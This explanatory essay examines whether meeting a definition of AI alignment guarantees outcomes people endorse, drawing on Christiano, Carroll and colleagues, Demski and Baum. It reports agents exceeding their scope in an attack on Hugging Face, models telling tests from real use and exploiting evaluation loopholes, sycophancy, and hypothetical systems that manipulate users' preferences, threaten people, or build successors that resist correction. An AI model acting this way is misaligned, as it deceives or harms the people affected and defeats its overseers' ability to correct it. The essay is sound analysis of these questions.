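# Whether satisfying a definition of AI alignment guarantees outcomes that people would endorse

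## What it would mean for a definition of alignment to guarantee an outcome

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Researchers have proposed many definitions of an "aligned" system. A system can meet one of these definitions and still produce results that people cannot accept, as a case from policing shows.

A police force uses software that sends more patrols to districts with more recorded crime. Officers there then record more crime, which leads the software to send even more patrols. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) takes this example from Ensign and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that this can become a runaway feedback loop even when the records are accurate wherever police are present. Suppose the software does what the force intended, which was to make patrols follow recorded crime, and the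 force is content, but people in the district reject the arrangement because officers stop them far more often than their neighbours a mile away.

The force here is the *operator*, the person or organisation whose wishes an AI system exists to serve. The *alignment target* is whatever the system has to match. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several candidates, including instructions, intentions, interests and values. The *outcome* is what happens in the world once the system is running, including side effects.

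Definitions of alignment fall roughly into two families. On a narrow definition, of which the researcher Paul Christiano's is the best known, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. On a broad definition, a system is aligned if it acts on what is good, or on what humans in general value, whatever its operator wants. Usage varies too much for a clean division. BlueDot, which teaches a course on alignment, lists ten definitions from researchers and companies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some definitions in use are incompatible. The patrol software meets a narrow definition, but the residents and the force would argue about whether it meets a broad one.

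The underlying worry goes back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules at the cost of the country's survival. Some machines act so fast and irrevocably that we lack the information to step in before they finish. Wiener warned that before starting such a machine, its makers need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

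Wiener's warning is narrower than its many later quotations suggest. It applies to machines that people cannot interrupt in time. It also treats "we" as a single party who sets the purpose and lives with the result, as the factory owner does. In the patrol case these are two parties, and the force could check its purpose against its own desires and find nothing wrong. Wiener recommends this check as a precaution and does not promise that a machine that passes it will turn out well.

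### The form of the inference

Anyone who moves from "this system is aligned" to "people will accept what it brings about" is relying on an argument of this shape:

1. System S satisfies definition D.
2. Further conditions C hold.
3. Therefore people P endorse outcome O.

To endorse an outcome is to approve of it, actually or hypothetically. A definition of alignment *guarantees* an endorsed outcome if meeting it, together with the stated further conditions, rules out every outcome that the relevant people would reject. A counterexample is a case in which the definition and the further conditions are met but those people would reject the outcome.

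Many alarming events therefore provide no evidence about whether alignment guarantees a good outcome. In 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Großmann, one agent noted that the exploit lay outside the intended scope but continued because its peers were doing the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the attack a "misalignment incident". The attack is bad news about how well current training works, but on METR's account the agents were not aligned, so it doesn't show what aligned agents would do.

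The patrol case is a better counterexample, but only once we specify what each letter stands for. Suppose D is the narrow definition with the police force as operator, P is the residents, and O is the concentration of patrols. Adding accurate records to C would not save the guarantee, because the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues describe can run away even when the records are accurate. If P is the force instead, the case is no longer a counterexample, because the force endorses the outcome. A guarantee is always relative to some group of people, so a claim that one holds can't be tested until it specifies P.

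A defender of alignment has a better reply than the one about accurate records, which is that the force wanted patrols to follow crime, not a loop that feeds on its own records, so the software was misaligned after all. This may be true of many actual police forces, but the reply is dangerous as a general policy. Großmann points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. If we wait for the outcome before choosing among these, we can describe almost any harm as unintended and never attribute harm to an aligned system. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system is aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later do severe damage, a test by consequences makes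 it misaligned in retrospect, and nobody can say how many years we must wait before the verdict is final. We have to fix D before we look at O, and the law of negligence is a better model for this because it judges an act by what was knowable when someone did it.

Some definitions explicitly include the outcome. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* makes avoiding a bad form of AI takeover the first condition for having solved the problem. This is a sensible way to name a goal, but it makes the step from "solved" to "no bad takeover" true by definition, and so gives no reason to expect that any particular method of building AI will prevent such a takeover. Likewise, if the further conditions in C include "and nobody minds the result", the inference is valid but uninformative. To be useful, C has to consist of things one could check without already knowing whether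 P approve, such as whether the system is competent or whether its operator wishes to harm anyone.

How much a definition must guarantee depends on O, and people often talk past each other because they have different outcomes in mind. Some hope that alignment will rule out catastrophe, while others hope for a world that people would be glad to live in. Gabriel observes that AI systems could be safe and reliable and still be a long way from "what we truly desire". A definition could therefore guarantee that we avoid catastrophe without guaranteeing that people would be glad to live in the resulting world.

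### Necessary, helpful, sufficient

The sentence "we need alignment for AI to go well" can mean three different things. It can mean that alignment is *necessary*, so there will be no good outcome without it, or that alignment is *helpful*, meaning it makes a good outcome more likely. The strongest claim is that alignment is *sufficient*, meaning that a good outcome follows given C. If E stands for "P endorse O" and Pr for probability, we can write these claims roughly as follows.

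- Necessary: Pr(E | not D) = 0
- Helpful: Pr(E | D) > Pr(E | not D)
- Sufficient: Pr(E | D and C) = 1

Counterexamples like those above bear only on sufficiency. Suppose a hundred aligned systems and a hundred misaligned ones go into use, with C in place for all of them, and people endorse the outcome in seventy of the aligned cases and none of the misaligned ones. The other thirty aligned cases show that alignment is not sufficient, but the figures are consistent with alignment being both necessary and helpful. If people also endorsed the outcome in twenty of the misaligned cases, alignment would not be necessary either, but it would still raise the chance of an endorsed outcome from 20% to 70%, which is an excellent reason to want it. "Alignment is not enough" therefore does not mean "alignment does not matter". Großmann, who argues at length that alignment is not enough, still calls it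 an important form of risk control.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in the field, reports that people who work on existential risk from AI often assume that "solving alignment" is enough for a good outcome. This is the researcher's impression, not a survey finding. Großmann finds the same assumption in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of AI development, which calls for a complete halt until someone has solved the alignment problem. The statement could also mean only that solving alignment is necessary, though naming a single condition for resuming does suggest that meeting it would be enough. BlueDot considers alignment and capability together "likely necessary, but insufficient", because a good outcome also requires moral philosophy to work out what we should intend, governance to deter harmful use, and a society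 resilient enough to absorb what goes wrong.

Some work also questions whether alignment is necessary for good outcomes. *Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes basing safety on an agent's capacity for logical reasoning. It argues that an agent which keeps improving will get better at escaping external constraints, whereas a safeguard built on reasoning would grow stronger as the agent improves. It doesn't show that this alternative works. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* considers separately what it would mean to solve, avoid and handle the problem, which leaves open that things could go well with the problem unsolved. For weak systems, alignment is plainly not strictly necessary, because a misaligned program may do no harm by luck or because somebody switches it off in time. The claim that alignment is necessary is plausible, if at all, only for machines of the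 sort that worried Wiener, which nobody can stop before the damage is done.

Helpfulness looks like the safest of the three, but even its safety depends on who the operator is. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment narrowly, with the developer as operator, and notes that it can make a system more dangerous if the developer intends it to be. Under a narrow definition, alignment makes good outcomes more likely only where operators mostly want things that other people can accept.

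### Competence, safety and assurance

An aligned system can still fail at its task. Anwar and colleagues count a system as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as intended, and they note that it may fail for lack of ability. BlueDot gives the example of software that tries to estimate house prices accurately but loses its owners a great deal of money. A system can also have an ability without reliably using it as intended. GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, could translate a list of fruit into French if a user set up the list so that the French word was the obvious continuation, but it did not reliably follow a plain request. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes alignment techniques as turning this existing ability into a product.

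Other definitions include competence in alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one view on which systems are aligned when they reliably carry out the tasks users give them, so aligning a system means making it better at its tasks. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that much current research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists do not yet know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Competence belongs in C if D concerns what a system is trying to do, but much of it is already in D if D concerns how the system behaves. The argument needs competence in at least one of these premises, and it is missing from both when a defender uses the "trying" definition to call a system aligned and the "behaving" definition to promise results.

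Safety is another distinct property, which *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions despite uncertainty about inputs, goals and conditions of use. Engineers who build aircraft or reactors have long separated what a system must do from what it must never cause. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers have blurred the two by treating a system that meets its intent as safe, and that a system can create hazards by meeting a well-intentioned specification. This criticism seems right to the extent that developers offer evidence that a system meets its intent as evidence that it is safe.

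But safety in this sense doesn't guarantee endorsement either. The 2025 definition covers only *unintended* harm, and Anwar and colleagues similarly refer to "unplanned" harms. A system that deliberately injures people exactly as its operator planned is aligned in the narrow sense and doesn't violate the literal wording of either safety definition, but its victims will not endorse the outcome.

*Assurance* means having evidence that a system is aligned or safe, whether from tests, study of its inner workings or the way its developer built it. A system can be aligned without anyone being able to know it. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* suggests that assurance may be a much harder problem than alignment, and that a company which calls its model aligned is reporting how the model seems to its staff. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports this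 suspicion, finding that testing before release has become less dependable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Assurance also has limits in principle, since Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that no procedure can decide, for every system as general as a Turing machine, whether it has a given non-trivial alignment property across all possible inputs. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out certifying simpler systems on narrower questions.

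Doubts about assurance are serious, but they concern whether we could ever know that premise 1 is true. To test sufficiency, we have to grant premise 1 and assume the engineers have built a system S that satisfies D. How much this concedes depends on the definition. Under a narrow one, the system is only trying to do what its operator wants, and its competence remains a further condition. Even so, the concession is generous given the state of the evidence, and it makes any counterexample harder to dismiss. If the residents object to patrol software that perfectly matches the force's wishes, and the force knows that it does, then better training or testing towards that same target would not have won them over.

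## What counts as people endorsing an outcome

The same residents could endorse the same patrols in one poll and reject them in another, depending on when they are asked, what they are told, or what the questions cover. A pollster could survey them before the software goes live or five years later, and could explain the feedback loop or leave it out. The questions could be about officers stopping people on their way to work, or about how the force came to buy the software.

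A complete claim of endorsement specifies who approves, when, with what information, and of what. The time matters because people can only approve of a forecast before the event, and afterwards the outcome may have changed the people who judge it. The information may be what people actually have, or it may be hypothetical, as with idealised preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more or reasoned better. The object may be the outcome or the process behind it. Supporters of a losing candidate can dislike the winner but accept the election, and residents who enjoy quieter streets can still object that nobody consulted them about the change.

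### Satisfaction, consent and goodness

People can be satisfied with an outcome without endorsing it, because satisfaction is a feeling and endorsement is a judgement. A gambler may enjoy every evening at the slot machines but believe that they are ruining him. People can also endorse something they dislike, such as a tax they voted for and still think is right, even though they hate paying it. A company that tracks clicks, hours of use or reported mood is measuring something closer to satisfaction.

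Consent is permission, which people normally give in advance, and it changes what others may do to them. A patient who consents to an operation and loses hearing in one ear may have no complaint against a careful surgeon, but she does not endorse the result. A man who arrives at the hospital unconscious can't consent to surgery, but he may endorse it when he wakes up.

An outcome can be bad even if people endorse it. A town may approve of a factory that brings jobs but poisons a village downstream. Counting the villagers' views as well deals with that case, but even unanimous approval can be mistaken. Everyone might welcome a new fuel before anyone knows it is toxic. Philosophers disagree about whether something could be bad if everyone would approve of it under ideal conditions. We can leave that question open here because a pollster records people's actual approval, which can be mistaken.

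### Second-order desires and adaptive preferences

The gambler resembles the unwilling addict in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). The addict wants the drug, but he also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt called a desire about a desire *second-order*. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. Both men may take the drug equally often, so a system that learns people's desires from their choices could easily treat them alike.

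This suggests that endorsing something means having a second-order desire for it, or wanting to want it. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being second-order doesn't explain why it should count as the person's real view. The objection is stronger for AI, because a system that can change what people want could presumably also change what they want to want.

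Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines preferences that are defective because of how they formed. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences *adaptive*. People come to want less because less is available, and they don't intend the change, unlike a monk who trains himself to want little. Suppose that after five years of constant stops the residents have given up going out after dark, and four in five tell the pollster that they don't mind the patrols. Some of them may have weighed safety against nuisance and changed their minds. Others may have adapted as the fox did. If the patrols thinned out and people started going out at night again, that would be one clue that their earlier contentment was adaptive.

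But adaptation is not always a defect. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted to a smaller set of options, and few people would say her new preference doesn't count. An endorsement based on an adaptive preference deserves closer scrutiny, but the adaptation alone is not enough reason to discard it.

### Approval that a system produces

An AI system can change the minds of the people who judge it, which is the central difficulty for any standard based on endorsement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging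 her. She ends up eating badly without guilt, truly satisfied, and endorses what the assistant did, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

Großmann calls the same effect on a larger scale *performative target shift*. An AI system's actions change the preferences and values that people later use to evaluate it, for instance by gradually making a whole society more accepting of AI agency.

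A small numerical case shows how much depends on the choice of judge. A user rates two outcomes, A and B, and a system can influence the user in a way that changes the ratings:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before influence | 10 | 4 |
| Rating after influence | 3 | 12 |

If the user's initial ratings are the standard, the system should deliver A, because 10 is higher than 4. If the final ratings are the standard, the system does best by influencing the user and then delivering B, which scores 12, compared with 10 for leaving the user alone and delivering A.

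The final standard compares the uninfluenced user's rating of 10 with the influenced user's rating of 12. If the influenced user rated B at only 9, the system would do better to leave the user alone. A system can therefore raise its score by making people more generous raters, even if it gives them nothing better. The initial standard has a different problem, because it gives A a 10 whether or not the system also influences the user, even though an influenced user would have to live with an outcome they now rate at 3.

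We could instead require both selves to approve, but their approval depends on what they compare the outcome with. If the user would get A without the system, B fails because the initial self would drop from 10 to 4. If the user would otherwise get B, A fails because the influenced self would drop from 12 to 3. In both cases the user keeps what they would have had anyway. If both selves rate the alternative at 0, A and B both pass, and the standard gives no way to choose between them. If both rate it at 5, neither A nor B passes, but alternating evenly between them does, since it averages 7 for the initial self and 7.5 for the influenced one.

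### Eight objectives for changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues built a general model of this problem. It extends the *Markov decision process*, which engineers often use to describe an AI system's task. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. The new model adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R<sub>θ</sub>. An action changes both the world and the person, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a leads from world state s and cognitive state θ to s′ and θ′.

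A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. The case of A and B is an example. In this model, a policy influences someone if it makes their sequence of cognitive states likely to differ from the one they would have had if the system had done nothing.

In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but he rates it at +100 once he believes the theories. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one. Its total is positive from the third step onwards, so the policy with the highest score turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

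Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Making people easier to please, if the gain outweighs the initial cost |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Almost any influence, even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Locking in early views, or pursuing an old ambition at the cost of later misery |
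| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the system | Influence that those selves would favour, but no help in improving on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how the person changes | No influence, and often no action at all |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Quick gains such as clickbait |
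| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favours, including moving the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become | Only what no such self rates below inaction, which is often nothing |

The entry for initial reward is the most surprising, because a system that only follows someone's original wishes seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that maximises his initial ratings pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every step at −10.

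ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the general form of requiring both selves to approve. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ,

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score according to θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This permits influence if every self agrees that the influence helps, as a good tutor's might. In Bob's case only inaction passes. The other seven objectives can all lead to policies that leave some version of the person worse off than if the system had never existed.

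Shortening the period over which a system plans solves only part of the problem. With a short horizon, slow kinds of influence stop being worthwhile. In the example of A and B, suppose the user can receive one of them at every step, and influencing the user takes one step in which they receive nothing. The system gives up 10 on that step and gains 2 on each later one, so influence increases the total reward only on runs of more than six steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for situations with two possible sets of ratings and a one-way change between them. If the influenced person's long-run average rating can exceed the best average available without influence, then real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough. But short horizons favour clickbait, which wins the next click and loses the user's trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer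 horizons.

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, so the examples don't show how often it would. The comparison also depends on knowing what "doing nothing" means, which is hard to define for a product that people already use every day. The disagreement between selves remains even under the model's generous assumption that we know everyone's ratings and how they change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that someone could retell Bob's story with the same numbers and make the influence look desirable, so we can't tell from the numbers whether a change was corruption or education. Frankfurt's second-order desires might help, but the model has no direct place for them, because its reward functions score what happens and not the change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as an extension.

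### Maximising endorsement

A designer might hope to avoid choosing among selves by training a system to predict what people would endorse and then to find whatever they would endorse most. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, argues from a precise notion of endorsement, which applies to a process and not to an outcome: you endorse a process if you would adopt its conclusions as your own on learning them. Suppose Alice does not yet know how likely Bob thinks some claim X is. She endorses Bob's opinion on X if

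Pr<sub>Alice</sub>(X | Bob's probability for X is p) = p.

People do not endorse every process in this way, even when the process is their own thinking. In a later essay, *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski notes that he would not defer to his self of a year from now about what he ate for lunch yesterday, and that courts may decline to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk.

The same essay argues that it makes no sense to endorse the option that maximises endorsement. We can reconstruct the reasoning as follows. People decide what to trust using rules of thumb that work tolerably well on the arguments and proposals they usually meet. A system that searches a vast range of options for the highest predicted endorsement will tend to find the rare ones on which those rules fail. Once people know how the system found its answer, the answer's high predicted endorsement is no longer a good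 reason to accept it.

Suppose that 99% of people would endorse one fraudulent answer among a thousand possible answers, and 95% would endorse the best honest one. A system that maximises endorsement always returns the fraudulent answer. A system that picks at random from the hundred most endorsed answers returns it 1% of the time, though its honest answers are on average worse than the best honest answer. Demski mentions this softer search, called *quantilising*, as the least we could do when we know a measure is imperfect.

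Demski suspects this but does not prove it, and it depends on the search being wide enough to reach the frauds. It still adds to Carroll and colleagues' analysis, because the maximiser exploits weaknesses people already have, without needing to change anyone's preferences.

The problem of influence also arises when a system learns from later feedback. Demski imagines an AI system that fully trusts whatever its future training will lead it to believe. If it expects people to conclude tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today, which is what they would want. But if it can manipulate people into approving of the manipulation, it counts that approval as equally good evidence. Demski concludes that such a system should discount feedback it obtained by manipulation. To do that, the system needs a standard for which ways of reaching a conclusion are legitimate, which a measure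 of endorsement alone doesn't provide.

### Corruption without bad intent

The AI safety writer Wei Dai worries that AI systems sincerely trying to help could still corrupt human values. He starts from adversarial examples, inputs that cause a machine-learning system to make bizarre mistakes. For example, an image classifier may label a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. If human values also give sensible answers only in a limited range of familiar situations, a helpful AI could push people outside that range. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, invent pleasures that part of their motivation can't resist, or produce, at their own request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even a system that is only trying to find out what people like best could end up searching for the inputs on which their judgement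 fails. Gut feeling and explicit reasoning offer some protection because they can check each other, but Dai points out that both can be wrong in the same direction.

Paul Christiano, whose narrow definition of alignment this worry challenges, agrees that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. He doubts that the comparison with machine learning adds much beyond this, since the available remedies look quite different. His main reply is that the problem is separate from alignment, because an aligned system on his definition can still make moral and psychological mistakes, just as a devoted human assistant can. He would also rather say that values evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve, because "corruption" suggests a sharper line than anyone can draw.

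Dai objects that this makes the problem sound too easy. If there are facts about what someone ought to value, a person can be wrong about how their values should evolve, and a system that follows their preference will help their values evolve in the wrong way. Christiano answers that it is reasonable to prefer that one's values "converge on the truth", and that people can also be mistaken about their own preferences.

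The two disagree mainly about priorities and about what alignment should include. Christiano's reply concedes that narrow alignment does not guarantee an endorsed outcome, because a system that may make psychological mistakes while trying to help may also damage its operator's judgement. Ruling this out would require a further condition, such as that the system can recognise which changes in its operator's values the operator has good reason to reject.

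### Experiments on sycophancy and persuasion

A system can win approval by adjusting its answers to its judges or by changing what the judges think. The first route includes *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter people or agree with them, which Sharma and colleagues documented in 2023. Carroll and colleagues connect sycophancy with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards those they prefer. Because people compare answers after reading them, this method resembles the final reward objective, and it can encourage any answer that wins the comparison, including one that flatters or hides information. Sycophancy makes approval a poor guide to quality, but it does not by itself show that anyone's values have changed, since someone who hears only agreement may keep the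 same views.

Persuasion experiments test the second route more directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four studies with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. Relative to that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, moved them by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among participants who had initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended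 up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing more text. When the researchers limited the systems to messages of human length at human typing speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier experiments, including a 2025 study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, also found that facts and evidence were what persuaded people. The evidence on tailoring messages to the individual is mixed. One 2024 study found a clear benefit, but a larger one from 2025 found only small effects.

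Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't support treating persuasion by facts as education rather than manipulation. Across the groups they compared, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Someone who endorses an outcome after such a conversation may therefore feel well informed without being so.

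The fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three studies who responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. They had preregistered the main studies but not this follow-up. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat approval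 straight after an interaction as a settled view.

These results are weak evidence about lasting values. Participants rated policies, and people can change their minds about a policy because they have heard new claims about its effects, without changing their values. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade, so the studies don't measure the unintended influence that worries Dai. The fading is reassuring about a single 14-minute conversation, but many people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

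## Narrow alignment: a system that tries to do what its operator wants

Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment concerns only motive, so he can treat the corruption of values as a separate problem. A system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", and the alignment problem is how to build powerful AI systems that are aligned in this sense. He compares an aligned system to a devoted human assistant, who may misread an instruction or overlook a side effect and still count as aligned.

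### "Trying" and "what H wants"

More knowledge makes A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Someone who has worked for H for twenty years guesses H's wishes better than a newcomer does, even if both are equally devoted. Christiano doubts that we can meaningfully ask whether a very simple system is aligned, such as a program that can't recognise H or communicate with H.

It is hard to say what an AI system is trying to do. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people choose a career to maximise their number of descendants. A system rewarded for pleasing H could likewise end up with a different aim that happened to please H during training.

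Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic. In a discussion with Dai, he distinguished what H currently wants, what H "actually wants" in some idealised sense, and what is good whatever H thinks. He meant the second. He pointed out that the everyday meaning of the phrase is already a little idealised, since someone helping you get what you want makes a mistake if they don't mention a fact that would completely change your mind. Dai had taken "wants" in the first sense, and said that this explained a large part of their disagreement. Christiano doesn't say how far the idealisation should go, and he counts working this out as part of the alignment problem.

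The sentence "A is trying to do what H wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* and *de re*. On the de dicto reading, A aims to do whatever H wants, and relies on its beliefs about H to work out what that is. On the de re reading, A is trying to do the particular thing that H in fact wants, perhaps without knowing or caring that H wants it. Christiano intends the de dicto reading. In his example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is buying apples only to do what H wants.

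A second system might buy oranges because its makers gave it a fixed goal of buying oranges. It does what H wants and, on the de re reading, is trying to do so, but it will keep buying oranges after H develops an allergy. The first system would stop as soon as it learned about the allergy. This difference is a good reason to care about the de dicto reading, even though A can satisfy that reading and still buy the wrong fruit.

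In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues instead ask how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". The system that buys apples fails this test if the user intended it to buy oranges. A resentful system passes for as long as it does what its user intends, even if it does so only because it expects its developers to catch it otherwise. Under Christiano's definition, the first system is aligned and the second is not. Behaviour is much easier to check than motive, but we can check it only in situations that have already come up, and we also want to know what a system will do in new ones.

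### Four cases

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to free up space on its servers. The system deletes a folder of scans that it mistakes for duplicates, and the hospital loses its only copies. The system was trying to do what the hospital wanted, but the hospital rejects the result. To guarantee an outcome its operator would endorse, the system must also be competent. It has to know enough about the world and its operator to succeed, or at least to recognise when it should ask.

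Christiano treats deciding when to ask as one more thing that an aligned system tries to get right, by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. Suppose the system is 98% sure that the scans are duplicates, that deleting the only copies would do the hospital 10,000 units of harm, and that asking would do 1 unit. The expected harm of deleting without asking is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 units, so the system should ask. But if it underestimates the scans' value and puts the loss at 20 units, it expects only 0.4 units of harm and deletes them without asking, even though it knows they might not be duplicates.

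Even a competent system can produce a bad outcome if its operator wants something self-destructive. A novelist asks her AI system to keep her working through the night for months, order stimulants and cancel her medical appointments. The system does all this flawlessly, and five years later she has a damaged heart and rejects what it did. The inference from alignment to endorsed outcomes therefore needs the further premise that H will go on endorsing what H wants. If she didn't know what the pills do to the heart, Christiano's mild idealisation handles the case, because a system trying to give her what she actually wanted would have told her. But if she knew the risks and thought the book was worth it, we would have to idealise her wants much further to call the system misaligned. The system would then have to override the considered wishes of a well-informed adult, which many people would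 also reject.

*Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum 2025) describes CritIs, an AI agent designed to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Terrorists control it, and it carries out a cyberattack that disrupts essential services and causes widespread harm. Baum uses the case to show that a safe system need not be ethical, where safety means robustness against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses. CritIs may be perfectly safe in this sense, because it never malfunctions. Baum doesn't offer the case as an objection to narrow alignment. But if we add that CritIs is trying to do what the terrorists want, it becomes a counterexample to the inference from narrow alignment to outcomes that people would endorse. The terrorists would endorse the outcome, but the people who lost power and water would not. The inference needs the further premise that the operator wants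 only things that the other people affected can accept.

This premise can fail even when the operator isn't a terrorist. In another of Baum's cases, Peter asks his AI agent, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, possibly by threatening the shift manager. If the threat would horrify Peter, Adam has misjudged what Peter wants. If Peter approves, Adam has followed his wishes in both result and method, but the manager still has grounds for complaint.

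It seems better not to repair the definition by requiring that the operator's aims be decent. Baum argues against the same change to the definition of safety. If autonomous weapons obeyed international law almost flawlessly in a war that both sides were fighting for money, Baum thinks we should call the weapons safe and the war unjust, because making "safe" depend on a moral standard would blur a useful distinction. Similarly, if "aligned" required a decent operator, an engineer who understood every detail of a system's motives still couldn't say whether it was aligned without also judging the person giving it instructions.

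The last case comes from Christiano's own list of ways an aligned system can go wrong. H asks an aligned system A to build a more capable assistant. A does its best and tests the new system B, which passes but turns out to be misaligned. A was trying to do what H wanted throughout. This could be called an honest mistake, and the missing premise is again partly competence. Unlike the deletion of a folder, though, this mistake can lead to further harm, because B can resist correction and build successors of its own. The inference therefore needs the premise that aligned systems build aligned successors. If each aligned system has a 95% chance of doing so, and misaligned systems never produce aligned ones, the chance that the latest system is aligned after ten generations is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%.

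A defender could reply that A and B form one system, which stopped being aligned when B went wrong. Dai raised a similar case, in which a perfect imitation of a well-meaning human consults a superintelligent question-answering machine and asks it something that causes it to pursue harmful ends. The researcher Rohin Shah considered this a failure of competence by the imitation. Dai answered that the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what H wanted. Christiano thought the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. If we follow him and count A and B as one system, the successor case stops being a counterexample, but then to tell whether A is aligned we have to know what it will build as well as what its motives are.

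### The case for a narrow definition

These cases show that narrow alignment does not guarantee an outcome people would endorse, but they are no objection to Christiano's definition, because he never claimed such a guarantee. He offered the definition to pick out one problem among many, that of making an AI system try to do what is right, and left aside the problem of working out what that is.

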